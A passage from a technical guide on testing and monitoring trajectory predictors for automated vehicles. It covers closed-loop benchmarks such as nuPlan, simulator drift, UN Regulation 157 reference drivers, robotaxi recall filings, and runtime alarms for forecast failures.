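The car in the side road shows why the upper layer still matters for safety. That car has to give way, so a reachable set based on traffic rules excludes the main road, and the fail-safe check allows the ego vehicle to hold its speed. The distance filter doesn't react because no car is in the lane. If the driver pulls out illegally, both layers react only then, and the stored manoeuvre may no longer be safe because it relied on the driver waiting. The contingency planner may already have slowed the ego vehicle, because its forecast includes drivers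 who break the rules.

The layers can also conflict. In the motorway example, the fail-safe manoeuvre moves onto the hard shoulder, while a distance filter might respond to the same cut-in by braking hard in the lane. Doing both at once could leave the car half across the line. Engineers can avoid this by checking the manoeuvre against the distance rules and by letting only one layer control the car once the manoeuvre begins. They should also record every intervention by the lower layers. Frequent interventions at one junction may mean the predictor is missing a mode there, or the assumed limits are too strict for normal traffic.

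## Testing predictor and planner together

A predictor and a planner can each pass their own tests and still drive badly together, because the planner may ignore an accurate forecast or overreact to a slightly wrong one. A closed-loop test runs them together and scores the driving.

### How a closed-loop test works

nuPlan, the benchmark behind most of the results below, starts each scene from a recording of real traffic. The simulator supplies the map and the positions and speeds of all road users, as a perception module would. The predictor makes its forecasts and the planner returns a trajectory. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along it, so the car can't follow a path that breaks the laws of motion. The cycle repeats every tenth of a second.

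The other road users can behave in two ways. *Replayed* agents follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Every planner meets identical traffic, which makes comparisons fair, but the traffic becomes less realistic as the test goes on. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 10 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle drives at 8 metres per second, the replayed car hits it from behind after ten seconds. For this reason, nuPlan counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault.

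Reactive agents in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They brake for the ego vehicle, but they never swerve or misjudge a gap. A planner that pushes into small gaps may therefore succeed more often in simulation than it would on a road.

Each scene's score is a weighted average multiplied by several pass-or-fail checks. The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving against the traffic. The weighted average covers progress, time to collision (the seconds until contact if both vehicles kept their speed), speed limits and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. A collision usually brings the score to zero, while a scene that fails only on comfort scores 14/16, or 0.875. One such collision therefore lowers the average score across scenes as much as eight scenes that fail only on comfort, so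 a report that gives only this average can hide a change in safety.

### Eight predictors and two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested six learned predictors in this loop: MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, each in a full-size and a smaller "Mini" version. They added a kinematic predictor, which extends an agent's current motion, and a perfect one, which gives the planner the recorded future. None of the learned models had trained on nuPlan data. The tests used the 50 interactive scenes chosen by conflict timing, each 15 seconds long, and replayed all other traffic.

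Each predictor was tested with two planners. The single-forecast planner uses only the most probable mode and penalizes closeness to other road users. The branching planner prepares a contingency plan for several modes. The error in the table is the average over six seconds for the best of six modes, measured during the simulated drives.

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Error | Collisions, single-forecast | Score, single-forecast | Collisions, branching | Score, branching |
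|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | – | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.5 | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
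| Kinematic | – | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

One scene is 2% of the total, so collision rates of 2% and 8% differ by only three collisions, too few to rank the predictors. The difference between the planners is more convincing, because the branching planner had fewer collisions with all eight predictors, averaging 4.75% against 13.75%. Its lowest score, with kinematic forecasts, was as high as the single-forecast planner's best, with perfect forecasts. In these scenes, a better planner improved results more than a perfect predictor did. The branching planner also drove about 10% slower and a little less smoothly.

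With perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner collided in six scenes and the branching planner in one. At least five of the six collisions were therefore avoidable, even though the replayed traffic couldn't brake. Branching cannot explain this difference, because a perfect forecast leaves only one future to prepare for. A likelier explanation is that the branching planner first works out which positions the car can safely occupy, while the single-forecast planner can accept less clearance in exchange for more progress.

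MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and needed 37 milliseconds per forecast instead of 60. With the branching planner, MTR-Mini scored higher than MTR and collided less often. With the single-forecast planner, both models scored the same, but MTR-Mini had two more collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that large models overfit the datasets they train on. On the full nuPlan validation set, which was new to both models, each had an average error of 0.64 metres.

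The researchers also sorted the runs into four groups by forecast error. With the branching planner, driving was close to that achieved with perfect forecasts up to an average error of about 1.3 metres. That corresponds to an error of roughly 3 metres at six seconds, since the learned models' final errors were about 2.3 times their average errors. The 1.3-metre figure is only a rough guide to where driving starts to get worse, because it is the edge of a group of runs with one planner. With the single-forecast planner, better accuracy brought no clear benefit. Autobot, whose forecasts flicker the most, did much worse than the other models with that planner but only slightly worse with the branching one.

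### Accuracy on recordings and accuracy in traffic

In 2023, Tran and colleagues investigated why accuracy and driving quality can diverge. They ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic in which other road users react. They trained the learned predictors on scenes recorded in the same simulator, so a change of dataset could not explain poor results. They compared driving quality with each predictor's average error on recordings and its average error during the drive itself.

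Prediction error on recordings did not track driving quality. With the DESPOT planner, larger errors on recordings tended to go with better driving, although Tran and colleagues treat that trend as unreliable. Prediction error during the drive tracked driving quality much more closely with both planners. The researchers estimate that the dynamics gap, the effect of a forecast on the traffic it predicts, accounts for 77% of the mismatch between error on recordings and driving quality for their simpler planner, RVO, and 70% for DESPOT.

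Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per predictor. Causation may run partly in the other direction, since a car that drives smoothly may meet calmer traffic that is easier to forecast. The predictors are now old, so the mechanism is more useful today than the ranking. Teams still need the closed-loop test, because it is the only way to measure the error during the drive.

In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, the error during the drive didn't predict the ranking either. Wayformer had the smallest error, but the branching planner drove best with MTR-Mini. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because replayed traffic doesn't react to the car, and such reactions cause most of the dynamics gap. The six learned models' errors also differed by only about 30 centimetres, too little to tell them apart with 50 scenes.

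### Current benchmarks and the drift they reveal

The most widely used nuPlan test is Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner, FlowDrive*, with a rule-based one, PDM-Closed. In every cycle, it rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds and follows the best one left. If none is left, it brakes hard. The table gives scores out of 100, including those for interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers.

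| Planner | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 | 14.8 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive* (learned, with rules) | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

The recorded human path loses 13 points when traffic reacts, because it can't adapt to cars that depart from the recording. The purely learned planner loses 6 points, and the planners with rules lose 2 or less. FlowDrive* and Mosaic score above the human driver in replayed traffic, which suggests that the highest scores partly reflect how well a planner fits the scoring rules.

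A few scenes decide the ranking near the top of Val14. Mosaic leads FlowDrive* by 1.2 points in reactive traffic, and it scored zero on 15 fewer scenes, which is worth about 1.3 points. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 at-fault collisions that remained. Ten were unavoidable, because the scene began in or just before a collision or contained objects that were not there. Two were the other driver's fault. Four came from the constant-velocity forecast in the safety check or from noisy detections, so a better predictor could prevent at most four collisions in 1,118 scenes, which makes Val14 a poor test of long forecasts.

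Harder sets leave more room for improvement. On Test14-hard, *MISTY* (2026) reports that its planner scored 80.3 in replayed traffic and 82.2 in reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 65.1 and 75.2. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that the set consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, and the scenes may not be the hardest for other planners.

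These benchmarks differ in the kinds of drift they can reveal:

| Test | Who acts on their own outputs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, replayed traffic | The ego vehicle, for a whole scene | Ego drift | Other drivers' reactions |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | The ego vehicle and simple simulated drivers | Ego drift and some effects of interaction | Swerving, mistakes and law-breaking |
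| NAVSIM | Nobody | Errors in a single four-second plan | Ego drift |
| Waymo sim agents | Simulated traffic, for eight seconds | Drift in the traffic model | The planner under test |

NAVSIM tests camera-based planners. The planner receives recorded images and outputs one trajectory, and the benchmark simulates the car following it while the recorded traffic replays. The planner never receives images from positions its own driving led to, so ego drift can't appear. A newer version adds tests that start from slightly shifted positions, which can measure whether a planner recovers from an offset but not whether it would have drifted there.

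Waymo's sim agents challenge tests models that simulate traffic. Each model generates many versions of the next eight seconds, and the benchmark measures how well the speeds, distances and collisions in them match the statistics of real traffic. The model trained with CAT-K received its realism score of 0.770 on this benchmark. A high score means the simulated traffic stays realistic for eight seconds, about half the length of the scenes in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) also tests traffic models over eight seconds, using 2,636 nuPlan scenes and simulating the 64 agents nearest to the ego vehicle.

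### When the simulator drifts

Simulators that generate the planner's camera images can drift too. *HorizonDrive* (May 2026) describes a model that takes the last 11 frames, the map, the outlines of other road users and the ego vehicle's movement. It generates the next ten frames, about one second of video, and feeds them back as input, so small errors build up. If the generated road slowly bends away from the map, a planner may steer off the map's road while following the one it sees, and the test will count this as the planner's error.

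HorizonDrive reduces this drift the way closed-loop training reduces ego drift. The model first runs on its own outputs, then learns to produce the real next frames from that degraded history. A faster model learns from it over 20-step rollouts. The table compares HorizonDrive with three other training methods on the same base model and data, over videos of about 20 seconds. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower values are better in every column.

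| Method | FID | Heading error | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonDrive | 13.8 | 2.60° | 3.27 |
| LongLive | 29.1 | 3.28° | 3.65 |
| Self-Forcing++ | 28.8 | 3.78° | 3.61 |
| Self-Forcing | 41.5 | 3.47° | 6.22 |

Rollout length in training mattered. With single-step training rollouts, HorizonDrive's heading error was 3.39° and its path error 5.42. Measured step by step, HorizonDrive's image quality stayed level, while Self-Forcing++'s worsened steadily.

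Some drift remains. A heading error of 2.6° held over 50 metres moves the car 2.3 metres sideways, although part of the measured error may come from the software that estimates the camera's position from the images. The path error ignores timing, so a simulated car that reaches a junction a second late can still score well. On the researchers' own recordings, which include faster driving, the heading error was 3.67° and the path error 5.29. The paper reports measurements only up to about 20 seconds. For one-minute videos and for runs with a planner in the loop, it shows only example images.

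A team can look for simulator drift in four ways:

- **Replay a human drive.** Feed the recorded movements of the human driver into the simulator and compare the result with the recording at every second, including the timing. No planner is involved, so any growing error comes from the simulator or the measurement.
- **Score each step separately.** An average over the whole video can hide a steady decline.
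- **Restart before the failure.** If the planner fails after 15 seconds but is still close to the recorded path, restart the simulator from the real images at 12 seconds. If the failure disappears, simulator drift is a likely cause.
- **Remove the images.** Run the same scene with exact positions instead of generated images. A planner that succeeds there but fails with images has a problem with perception or with the simulator.

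Simulated traffic needs a similar check. Before adding a planner, the team can run the traffic model alone and plot, for each second, the share of simulated cars that leave the road or overlap.

### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Some collisions in testing are unavoidable, so a collision doesn't always mean that the automated vehicle drove badly. Under UN Regulation 157, the standard is whether a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the collision. Annex 3 of the regulation describes two simulated drivers for three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

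| When a car cuts in | Driver model 1 | Driver model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a risk when | The car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane and less than 2 s from a collision | The car is moving across and the gap is below a calculated safe distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Full, about 7.6 m/s² | In proportion to the risk, up to 4 m/s² at first and 6 m/s² in an emergency |

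The second driver looks further ahead. When the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second and the other car at 20, the second driver begins to brake gently at a gap of about 70 metres, while the first detects no risk until the gap is 10 metres.

The models can give different results for the same event. Suppose that, at these speeds, the other car is moving sideways at 1 metre per second and is 8 metres ahead when its centre passes the 0.375-metre limit. The first driver starts braking when the gap is 2.25 metres and hits the car with a speed difference of about 3.4 metres per second, so the collision counts as unpreventable. The second driver starts braking 0.4 seconds earlier and just avoids the collision.

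The regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. At a speed difference of 5 metres per second, the system must avoid the collision if more than 0.77 seconds remain before impact when the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. In this case, with lanes 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, about 0.8 seconds remain, so the system must avoid the collision.

To use the models as a test, engineers vary the gap, the speed difference and the sideways speed, and run the reference driver in every combination. The automated vehicle should avoid each collision that the reference driver avoids. According to Annex 3, automated systems may also avoid some collisions that it classes as unpreventable. Engineers can learn little about eight-second forecasts from the test, because these events last only a few seconds. The test also doesn't cover junctions.

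The current main text of the regulation has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) lists four supplements up to June 2025, which deal with other matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. In June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader rule for automated driving systems, Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and set strict credibility criteria for virtual test tools. A manufacturer that relies on a learned simulator will probably have to show how far the simulator drifts.

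### A test plan

The numbers in this plan are starting points for a team to adjust.

1. **Scenes.** Use at least 300 interactive scenes, chosen by conflict timing and not by where one planner failed, and add a random sample of ordinary driving. If a system has no collisions in 300 scenes, its true collision rate in such scenes could still be as high as 1%. With 50 scenes, it could be 6%. Remove scenes with unavoidable collisions or false detections before looking at any results.
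2. **Baselines.** Run every scene with perfect forecasts, with constant velocity and with the current release.
3. **Traffic.** Use replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, and change nothing else between runs. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) does this with ordinary and hostile versions of a learned traffic model, with at most two hostile agents at a time. It gives unfinished runs a score of zero, which prevents a planner from gaining by failing early. Other statistics should not leave out those runs either.
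4. **Seeds.** Train each predictor at least three times from different random starting points, and run scenes with random traffic five times each. Average the runs within a scene before estimating the uncertainty, because 300 scenes run five times are still only 300 scenes.
5. **Paired comparison.** Compare two versions on the same scenes and count the scenes in which only one of them collides. If the split is four to one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.
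6. **Horizons.** Test forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds with the same time step and planner settings, at the intended replanning period and at one shorter and one longer.
7. **Injected errors.** Add realistic errors to perfect forecasts, as described below.
8. **Reference driver.** Run the cut-in, cut-out and braking tests with both driver models.

Injected errors measure how much forecast error the planner can tolerate. For each agent,

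test forecast = true future + λ × recorded error

The recorded error comes from the team's own predictor on other scenes, for an agent of the same type and similar speed. With λ = 0 the forecast is perfect, and with λ = 1 it is about as wrong as the real predictor. Setting λ = 2 doubles the recorded error, so 1.4 metres at three seconds and 3.6 at five become 2.8 and 7.2 metres. The test needs replayed traffic, because reactive traffic has no single true future.

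Errors should come from whole sequences of consecutive forecasts, because a real predictor can make the same mistake for several seconds, while fresh random noise in every cycle would mostly cancel out. Negative values of λ reverse the errors, so an agent forecast too far from the ego vehicle's path becomes one forecast too close. Separate runs should delete the mode the agent actually followed, because larger position errors do not reproduce a wrong guess about its intention.

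The team should fix the pass criteria before the first run, for example:

| Measure | Passes if |
|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | There are none in scenes that the planner completes safely with perfect forecasts |
| Reference-driver tests | The car avoids every collision that either driver model avoids |
| Ego drift | The average offset from the planned lane is no larger in the last five seconds than in the first five |
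| Tolerance to forecast error | Collisions do not increase between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5 |
| Progress | The car covers at least 95% of the distance covered by the current release |
| Comfort | Hard braking is no more frequent than in the current release |

The value of λ at which collisions first appear shows what to work on next. Collisions at λ = 0 come from the planner or the test scenes, and no predictor can prevent them. If collisions first appear between 0 and 1, a better predictor or wider margins should help. If they first appear above 2, a more accurate predictor is unlikely to prevent collisions in these scenes, and a smaller, faster one may do just as well.

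## Checking forecasts on public roads

Recall filings are the most detailed public accounts of forecasts that failed in real traffic. In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to the company's own cars, and the company has often installed it before filing the report.

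### Four forecasts that ended in crashes

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes how a wrong prediction of another driver's intention led to a crash on 3 June 2022. One of the company's driverless cars was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

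Cruise counted one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. The true rate is hard to estimate from a single collision and could be as high as one in 26,000 turns at 95% confidence. The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise argued that its software had chosen the lesser of two risks, but also reported that its next release would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

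Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, in which a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The bus had pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and as it moved into the lane, its rear section hid its front section. The bus then slowed down, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear along with it, and the car braked too late.

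Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 with a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it partly blocked the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo attributed them to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion but did not report what the software had predicted. The second collision shows that prediction errors are not independent across a fleet, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake.

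A robotaxi crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 involved an overconfident forecast. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, plan its path around that forecast, and be unable to respond in time when the car stopped. The robotaxi in the Las Vegas crash was empty, and nobody was hurt.

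### Would the usual defences have helped?

The filings do not answer this question, so every entry in the table is an inference from the companies' descriptions.

| Crash | More frequent replanning | Wider margins | A prepared way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Unlikely, because the car had already stopped in the junction | Unlikely, because a wider margin around the wrong forecast also calls for braking | Probably, if one branch had the other car going straight |
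| Cruise, bus | No, if each new forecast repeated the same assumption | Probably, if measured from the visible rear of the bus | Probably, if it allowed for the bus braking |
| Waymo, towed pickup | No, for the same reason as with the bus | Probably, given the low relative speed | Possibly, if the check did not use the wrong forecast |
| Zoox, creeping car | Only if the robotaxi was still far enough away | Possibly, if calibrated on cars that creep forward | Probably, if one branch had the car stopping in the way |

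After the Cruise car had stopped partway through its turn, a corrected forecast would have helped only if the car had time to move away. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it would need 2.1 seconds to move 4.5 metres, and a car at 40 mph covers 38 metres in that time. A safety check based on traffic rules might also have missed the danger, because it could have excluded the possibility that a car in a right-turn lane would go straight.

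A simple rule based on the measured gap could have been enough for the bus. Suppose, for illustration, that both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the bus brakes at 3 metres per second squared. To avoid a collision, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared has to start braking within 1.4 seconds of the bus. The forecast therefore has to be right about the next second or two, and extending it to eight seconds would not have helped.

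In the Zoox case, speed determines whether a late correction is still useful. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and 35 metres from 45 mph.

### What the filings leave out

The companies write these filings themselves, and they have an interest in presenting a crash as rare and its cause as already fixed. NHTSA can question an account, and Cruise filed its 2022 report after the agency suggested it. But none of the four filings gives the predicted positions, the probabilities of the modes, how far ahead the wrong forecast reached, or a curve of error against horizon, so readers cannot tell from them whether the errors grew smoothly.

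The recall reports describe wrong assumptions about what a vehicle would do, but this doesn't mean that gradual drift is harmless on the road. Replanning may correct most gradual errors before they cause a crash, and a wrong forecast that causes no crash or complaint is unlikely to lead to a recall.

Forecasts can also predict collisions that would not happen, and braking for them can lead to a rear-end crash. On 28 April 2024, a motorcycle passing between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco. In a chronology written for a 2025 recall, Zoox reported that its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Four days earlier, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle that braked too hard for a cyclist. Zoox told NHTSA that it did not consider either problem a defect, because both were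 rare and minor.

### Recent recalls name other causes

Zoox filed another recall three weeks after the one for the creeping car. An e-scooter rider had hit a stopped robotaxi and fallen beside it, and the robotaxi then began to move, without touching the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to the software losing track of a person lying close to the car at speeds below half a metre per second. A better forecast of the rider's path would not have fixed this, because the failure was in detection.

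The 2026 filing closest to a prediction failure comes from Avride, which tests automated cars with a human operator on board. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles that could move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a car there. The report lists the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could describe a bad forecast, a bad plan or both. Avride's updates restricted these manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. NHTSA counted 16 crashes, one with an injury, when it opened its investigation in May 2026.

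Other recent recalls concern what the car recognised or how it responded:

- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones, because they did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
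- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software that might not detect heavy smoke near a fire.

In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. This collision resembles the bus crash because in both cases the car needed to respond correctly to something it could no longer see, though Waymo did not call it a prediction error.

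### Logging forecasts against outcomes

Crashes are too rare to show whether a predictor is getting better. Cruise's cars crashed once in 123,560 left turns. To show at 95% confidence that the crash rate had fallen below that, they would have to make about 370,000 more left turns without a crash. Forecast errors provide evidence much sooner, because the car can compare each forecast with what the agent then did.

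To check its forecasts on public roads, the car stores every mode with its probability and predicted spread, along with the software version. It then compares the forecast with the agent's measured position after one, three, five and eight seconds. The table shows how far a car at 40 mph travels before each result is available.

| Forecast length | Distance travelled | Main use of the result |
|---|---|---|
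| 1 s | 18 m | Alarms in the car |
| 3 s | 54 m | Alarms about conditions that last, such as heavy rain |
| 5 s | 89 m | Checking margins across the fleet |
| 8 s | 143 m | Checking margins across the fleet |

Longer forecasts are harder to check because agents move out of sight. If an oncoming car is 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and both are travelling at 40 mph, the oncoming car will be 47 metres behind after three seconds and 226 metres behind after eight. The vehicles still visible after eight seconds will therefore be mostly those travelling in the same direction, which are probably easier to predict than crossing traffic. Engineers should report the share of forecasts with a known outcome at each horizon, because otherwise the long forecasts will look more accurate than they are.

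Coverage also needs to be checked separately for each situation in the log, because good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in a rare situation. Suppose 21 of 100 different cars creeping out of driveways left their 90% regions within three seconds. If the regions were accurate, about 10 cars would leave them, and 21 or more would do so in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

Zoox has published an example of this kind of search, although it covered the robotaxi's own path rather than forecasts. In August 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the opposing lane. Zoox then searched its field data until early December and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes. One event would not have revealed all of them,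 and the first software update fixed only some.

### Alarms while driving

Fleet logs help engineers improve the next release, but a car may also need to react to a bad forecast during the drive. A predictor's own uncertainty is not a reliable warning. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes silent failures, in which accuracy collapses but forecasts still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. The Zoox crash seems to fit this description.

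Guo and Su therefore watch the prediction errors themselves. They treat the problem as *changepoint detection*, which means finding the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. A simple version keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + error / usual error − 1.5)

Suppose the usual error of a one-second forecast is 0.2 metres and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5. In normal driving, most errors are less than 1.5 times the usual one, so the total stays close to zero. If the errors triple to 0.6 metres, the total grows by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 at each check and passes 5 at the fourth. With ten checks a second, the alarm sounds after about 0.4 seconds of large errors. It can take up to another second before that for the first large error to become measurable.

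Consecutive errors are related, so a real detector cannot treat each one as independent evidence. Guo and Su found that errors in familiar conditions fit a *hidden Markov model*, in which the error level depends on an unobserved state that changes over time. Their detector accounts for the relation between errors and doesn't need to know in advance what a failure looks like. They prove limits on its delay and false alarm rate, and report that it reduced the delay on three real driving datasets.

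A surprise-based alarm can trigger only once the forecast error is large enough to detect. If a predictor forecasts that a creeping car will accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared, but the car stays where it is, the error reaches half a metre after 0.8 seconds. In that time, an ego vehicle at 40 mph travels 15 metres. An emergency stop takes another 29 metres, so the alarm is useful only if the creeping car is at least 44 metres away when the forecast goes wrong. At shorter distances, the ego vehicle needs a plan that already allowed for the other driver stopping.

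Other detectors look for unfamiliar scenes or for signs of trouble inside the driving model. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews several, including one that checks the planned path against the forecast motion of other road users and hands control to a fallback controller if they conflict. This check catches a bad plan but inherits any error in the forecast. The paper's own monitor is for models that write out their reasoning before they drive. It checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described, but could miss an error if the reasoning and the path rest on the same wrong forecast.

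### Why a good detector score can mislead

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared detectors that use a driving model's internal representation with simpler ones that use the car's speed, planned path and route command.

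The route command alone detected wrong planned headings with an AUROC of 0.795. The command only indicates whether the car should turn or go straight, so it can't tell a bad turn from a good one. It scored well because wrong headings are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where these failures are most common, every detector was close to guessing. Adding the model's internal representation raised the overall score by too little to distinguish from chance.

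Suppose 20% of cases are turns, 30% of which fail, and 80% are straight driving, 2% of which fail. An alarm that sounds on every turn has an AUROC of 0.82, although it cannot distinguish the turns that fail from those that don't. A team should therefore calculate AUROC separately for turns, straight driving and any other group with a different failure rate.

False alarms matter as well. A detector that checks once a second and is wrong in 0.1% of checks gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one caused hard braking, the car would often risk being hit from behind, as in the two Zoox crashes with motorcycles. Passengers might not notice if the car only slowed slightly and left a larger gap.

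### Slowing down and restricting routes

The car's response can depend on how strong the evidence is that its forecasts are wrong. After a weak alarm, it can slow down and widen its margins. After a stronger one, the planner can prepare for more possible futures or ask a remote operator for help. If no new plan passes its safety check, the car can use its stored fail-safe trajectory.

When a problem affects the whole fleet, the company can keep its cars out of the conditions where it occurs. The table shows restrictions that companies have used.

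| Problem | Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | No left turns across oncoming traffic, and a smaller service area | Until after the update of 6 July 2022, then lifted gradually |
| Zoox, creeping car | All driverless operation paused, then only roads above 40 mph excluded | Two days for the full pause, about a week for faster roads |
| Waymo, flooded lanes | Limits based on weather and changes to the maps | From 20 April 2026, as an interim measure |
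| Waymo, construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving | 19 May to 25 June 2026 |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | Stronger measures to avoid active fire scenes | Interim, before the update of 15 July 2026 |

Zoox could narrow its restriction quickly because its simulations and analysis showed that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. It resumed service on slower roads on 10 April, a day before it confirmed the root cause. It updated all its vehicles on 16 and 17 April and resumed service on faster roads.

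This approach works only if the company can identify the risky condition in advance. Speed limits, left turns and weather are known before the car sets off, but a tow truck pulling a pickup at an angle can appear on almost any road. Waymo quickly released a software update for that problem, and the rollout to every affected car ran from 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024.

A restriction can also move the risk elsewhere. A robotaxi that avoids freeways makes longer trips on city streets, where it encounters more pedestrians and junctions. The company should therefore check both whether the original problem has stopped and how its cars' exposure to other risks has changed.

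### Checking again after an update

Software updates can introduce new errors or fail to remove old ones. Cruise introduced the fault behind the bus crash in a release on 12 January 2023, 70 days before the collision. Waymo completed an update in November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported in its investigation happened after the update, and in November 2026 it began to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

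Waymo resumed freeway driving in June 2026 with software meant to recognise construction zones better. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

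Engineers can start checking an updated predictor before its release by running it on stored recordings and comparing its errors with the old version's at one, three, five and eight seconds, separately for each situation. They should also replay every past failure, including those found on other companies' cars, since any predictor could mispredict the motion of a towed pickup or an articulated bus.

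The new version also needs new margins, because conformal calibration measures the errors of one particular predictor. If an update halves the error for most cars but doubles it for cars creeping out of driveways, the old margins are too wide for most cars and too narrow for the ones leaving driveways. The alarm thresholds also need resetting, since the usual error has changed.

Stored recordings cannot show how other drivers will react to the new software, so the company has to repeat the calibration with data from the road. Releasing the update to part of the fleet first limits the risk. Suppose a company updates 100 of its 1,000 cars, and each drives ten hours a day and meets a creeping car every five hours. The updated cars record 200 such encounters a day, or 1,000 in five days. If each car met an articulated bus pulling out in front of it only once in 500 hours, the same cars would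 need 500 days to record 1,000 encounters. The company would then have to rely on simulation and replayed recordings for most of its evidence.
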